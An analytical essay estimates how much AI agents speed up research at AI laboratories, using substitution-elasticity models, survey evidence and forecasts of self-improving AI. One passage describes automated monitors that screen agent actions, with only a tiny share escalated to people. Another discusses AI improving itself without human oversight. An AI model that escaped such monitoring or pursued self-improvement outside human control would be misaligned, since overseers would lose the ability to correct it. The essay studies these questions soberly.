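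Researchers move their time to wherever it is most useful. If code and other work are hard to substitute, faster coding leads researchers to spend less time on code and more on the rest. For total code to rise eightfold, AI must then have made coding about 23 times as fast, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If the two substitute easily, researchers spend most of their time producing code, and a speed-up of about 5 times is enough. The overall gain is about the same in both cases because the larger speed-up applies to work that has become less important.

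The figure of eight is the weak point, because AI systems may write longer code for the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task when they could use AI. Dividing eight by a middle value of 1.83 leaves an increase of about 4.4 times. Kwa also considers whether AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code. With both corrections, the gain falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times.

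Researchers may also use AI for coding tasks that are barely worth doing, which the economist Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks". At METR, for instance, people have redone all of a project's statistics just to check one result. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

This estimate concerns only the researchers' labour. Progress also depends on how much computing power the company has for experiments, and AI agents don't create more of that. Kwa borrows a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

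pace of progress = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

If labour becomes 2.5 times as productive and computing power stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2.5^0.55, or about 1.7. To double the pace, labour would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. Anthropic's statement is therefore compatible with its eightfold increase in code. But Anthropic has not published its method, so it is unclear whether it would count 1.7 as "well short" of two.

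In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In METR's early-2025 experiment, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools are much better now and people have more practice with them, but such a large error is a good reason to distrust self-reports.

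METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic had cited a staff survey. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". This error added a negative answer, whereas the March poll probably erred in the other direction by overstating how much AI helps.

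### Choosing what to improve and checking the result

Zitong Yang, a computer scientist who completed a doctorate on self-improving AI at Stanford in March 2026, believes that such improvement still depends on people. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, reports two of his reasons. (Yang was about to join OpenAI when Schlak interviewed him in June, so he is hardly hostile to the companies.)

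One of Yang's reasons is that people choose the goals. A truly self-improving system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would divide that goal into smaller tasks on its own. With today's models, a person decides which part of the code the AI should improve. Anthropic's scale and OpenAI's account of its own staff both support him.

His other reason, which he considers the real gap, is that AI is not good enough at checking its own work. An AI that can't tell a good change from a bad one may get stuck after a single round of self-improvement. Schlak adds that Anthropic's developers have to check Claude's code line by line because it too often invents something that doesn't work. This is probably out of date or too strong, because an engineer who merges eight times as much code can't read all of it as carefully as before. Anthropic says human review has become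 a bottleneck and that Claude now reads every change.

AI can check some kinds of work much more easily than others. A timer and a set of tests can show whether a training program has become faster, but they can't show whether a research question was worth asking. The history of Stockfish suggests that people can keep making useful changes for a long time when they have a good test. The laboratories' experience suggests that AI can do the same, and that people's judgement matters most where there is no such test.

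As agents do more, people also see less of what they do. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviewed the records afterwards. According to Mint, it flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automatic checks, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one in 2,000 of those flagged, reached a person. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it means people mostly rely on AI systems to decide what they need to see.

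People's role is already smaller than it was a year ago. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* (late 2025 or soon after) listed three things AI systems still needed people to do: set goals, design experiments and decide which changes were real progress. By April 2026 Anthropic's automated researchers were designing their own experiments. The other two, setting goals and judging progress, are the ones Yang named.

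Models once failed to explain why a joke is funny and then became good at it, and Anthropic suggests that research judgement could improve in the same way. It also argues that good judgement may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well, and rarely from brilliant ideas.

This argument has some merit, but it understates how much new ideas contribute. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the Transformer and one other change brought most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023, a laboratory that only fixed what broke would have missed most of those gains.

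### What happens when people are outnumbered

Even if AI does a hundred times as much of the work on a new model as people do, how much the people matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between human and AI input. This is a different elasticity from the one between code and other work.

Let H be the human input, A the AI input and σ the elasticity. If both inputs have the same weight, research output is

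Y = (½H^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Suppose the human input, H, is 1 and the AI input, A, is 100. If people and AI are perfect substitutes, σ is infinite, ρ is 1, and output is the average of the two inputs, 50.5. Doubling the human input raises output to 51, a gain of about 1%.

Now suppose that they are strong complements, with σ = 0.5. Then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

Y = 2 / (1/H + 1/A).

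Output is now 2/1.01, or 1.98. Doubling the human input raises it to 2/0.51, or 3.92, a gain of about 98%.

| | Double the human input | Double the AI input | Remove the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | +1% | +99% | −1% |
| Elasticity of 1 | +41% | +41% | no output |
| Strong complements (0.5) | +98% | +0.5% | no output |

If human and AI work are strong complements, even unlimited AI input would raise output only from 1.98 to 2. People are the bottleneck, and each person becomes more valuable because so much AI work is waiting for a decision. If the two are perfect substitutes, the commenter is right that human help would hardly be worth the trouble.

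The ratio of 100 to 1 is only an example. OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 days per day of human work. Assuming an agent's hour were worth as much as a person's, doubling the human input would add 24% if agents and people were perfect substitutes and 61% if they were strong complements. At this ratio people matter a good deal in both cases, and the difference between the two grows as agents become more numerous.

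The evidence so far favours the view that AI and human researchers are complements. When Claude began to write most of the code at Anthropic, human reviewers became a bottleneck, which would not happen if an AI's work could replace a person's. The company's staff also have many more ideas and tools than they can follow up. At OpenAI, agents needed human help with most of the longer tasks they completed. Neither company reports any research that runs entirely without people.

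This evidence does not show that the elasticity is as low as 0.5, though. Kwa's calculation can't supply the number, because it concerns the elasticity between code and other work, and people and AI both do some of each. He does conclude that an elasticity below 0.5 between those two kinds of work is unlikely, since it would mean that AI had made coding more than 23 times as fast and that Anthropic's researchers now spent less than 17% of their time on it. But the eightfold increase in code fits elasticities of 0.5 and 2 about equally well, so even this indirect evidence is weak. A record of how researchers spend their time would better distinguish the two values, because they would spend 17% of it on code if the elasticity were 0.5 and 83% if it were 2.

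Anthropic's failure to double its pace of progress is also only weak evidence that people are a bottleneck, because a shortage of computing power would have the same effect. A laboratory could distinguish the two by giving some teams more people and others more computing power, then comparing how much each kind of team achieved.

The formula also leaves out the harm human input can do. In Vaccaro and colleagues' review, human input often did harm when the AI was better than the human. A researcher who overrules a good plan could lower output, whatever the elasticity. People are valuable complements only when they do something the AI does badly.

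The elasticity can therefore change. People and AI are complements today largely because the AI lacks certain abilities, above all in choosing problems and judging results. If it acquired them, it could replace people in every part of the process, and the two would become close to perfect substitutes. With a human input of 1 and an AI input of 100, the benefit of doubling the human staff would fall from 98% to 1% with no change in the number of people or agents. The value of human work might therefore stay high for years and then fall quickly. Measures such as Anthropic's 26% would give little warning of this if they rose steadily throughout.

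### When faster research leads to still faster research

A better model speeds up research, which brings the next model sooner. Whether this feedback makes progress accelerate depends on how much each model helps and on how much harder the next one is to build.

Suppose that a new model takes 12 months to develop, and that it and its successor each double the productivity of research labour. With computing power fixed, Greenblatt's formula implies that each doubling makes research 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If every model needs the same amount of research, the next will take 8.2 months and the one after that 5.6. If each model needs twice as much research as the one before, they will take 16.4 and 22.4 months. Progress slows in the second case even though AI is still improving AI.

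Progress can also speed up without any feedback. Kwa notes that the computing power available for AI is tripling every year, which by the same formula would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year even if AI did none of it. In one case he considers, computing power rises eightfold over two years while researchers become 3.5 times as productive. Progress then becomes about five times as fast, with computing power contributing a factor of 2.5 and labour a factor of 2. Someone who saw only the fivefold increase might credit AI with all of it.

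Anthropic expects the acceleration to compound even if Claude never develops good research judgement, because each person will direct more and more work. This is doubtful if people remain a strict bottleneck. *Amdahl's law*, which engineers apply to computers and Anthropic applies to organisations, limits the gain from speeding up part of a process. If a fraction f of the work stays at its old speed, the whole can never become more than 1/f times as fast. Anthropic suggests that choosing directions is a single-digit percentage of the work. At 5%, the limit would be a factor of 20, which would still be an enormous change. To go further, people would have to choose directions faster or let AI choose them.

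OpenAI aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human supervision.

Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, told Schlak that he sees about a 10% chance that AI will be able to improve itself without people within two years, and a 50% chance within five. He co-founded a company that has raised more than $650 million to build such AI. Yang isn't sure that AI models will ever be able to improve themselves on their own.
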